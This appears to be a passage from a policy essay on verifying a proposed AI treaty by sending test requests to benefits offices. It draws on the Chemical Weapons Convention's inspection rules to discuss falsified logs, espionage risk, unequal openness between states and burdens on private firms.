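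An office that falsified its log from the start might still escape detection, because a fingerprint shows only whether the log was changed after the fingerprint was made. The inspectors could interview the caseworkers, but the Chemical Weapons Convention lets representatives of the host state sit in on such interviews and object to questions, which would discourage frank answers.

### Cover for espionage

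A hostile state could use the tests to learn which forged documents an office accepts, find employees it might recruit, or send malicious code in an attachment. Registration would reduce this risk if the neutral body inspected every document and sent the requests itself. The chemical treaty has similar safeguards. States can reject individual inspectors in advance, and a challenge inspection team may not include nationals of the accusing or accused state.

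Foreign intelligence agencies can already send fake applications, so they would probably learn little more from registered tests of ordinary benefits offices. The neutral body is a bigger worry because it would hold working false identities for many countries, making it worth infiltrating. Baker and colleagues warn that verification can expose sensitive information and concentrate power. As a safeguard, the body could issue each identity for a single test and cancel it afterward.

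### Unequal openness

Under equal quotas, some states would still learn more than others. In an open country, outsiders can write to thousands of public bodies and companies, and journalists and courts may expose violations without any test. A government that monitors foreign mail and controls what its offices say could recognize test requests more easily and send them to careful staff.

Suppose that a fifth of the offices in both an open country and a closed one break the rule, and that a test catches a violator 94% of the time. If testers can reach 20 offices in the open country, they have a 98% chance of finding at least one violation. If they can reach only five in the closed country, the chance falls to 65%, although violations are equally common.

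The treaty could require every member to open the same number and kinds of offices to testing, and have the neutral body mail the requests from inside the host state. Access would then be equal, but the tests would not be equally secret, because a government that controls the post, the identity register and the offices could combine their records to identify the test requests. This is the hardest objection to answer. An open country might still accept the treaty if it expected testing to reveal some violations it would otherwise miss, but it would have to treat a clean result from a closed country with caution.

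### Pressure on private firms

A government that signs a treaty also commits companies that never agreed to it. In the United States, under BIS's *CWC Clarification Procedures (Consultations and Challenge Inspections)*, a private facility has four hours to consent to a challenge inspection. If it does not, BIS helps the Justice Department seek a criminal warrant. Unlike a large chemical company, a small firm that screens job applicants may not have lawyers who can respond that quickly.

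The rules also give companies some protection. An inspection must be as unintrusive as possible. The facility can comment on the final report and must report what the inspection cost, which at least creates a record of the burden. An AI treaty could go further by reimbursing firms, withholding their names unless they refuse to correct a violation, and giving small firms more time once they have secured their records.

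Negotiators could avoid most of the problem by testing only public bodies at first. But a ministry could then hand its decisions to a contractor, so the treaty would have to cover any company that makes decisions for a government.
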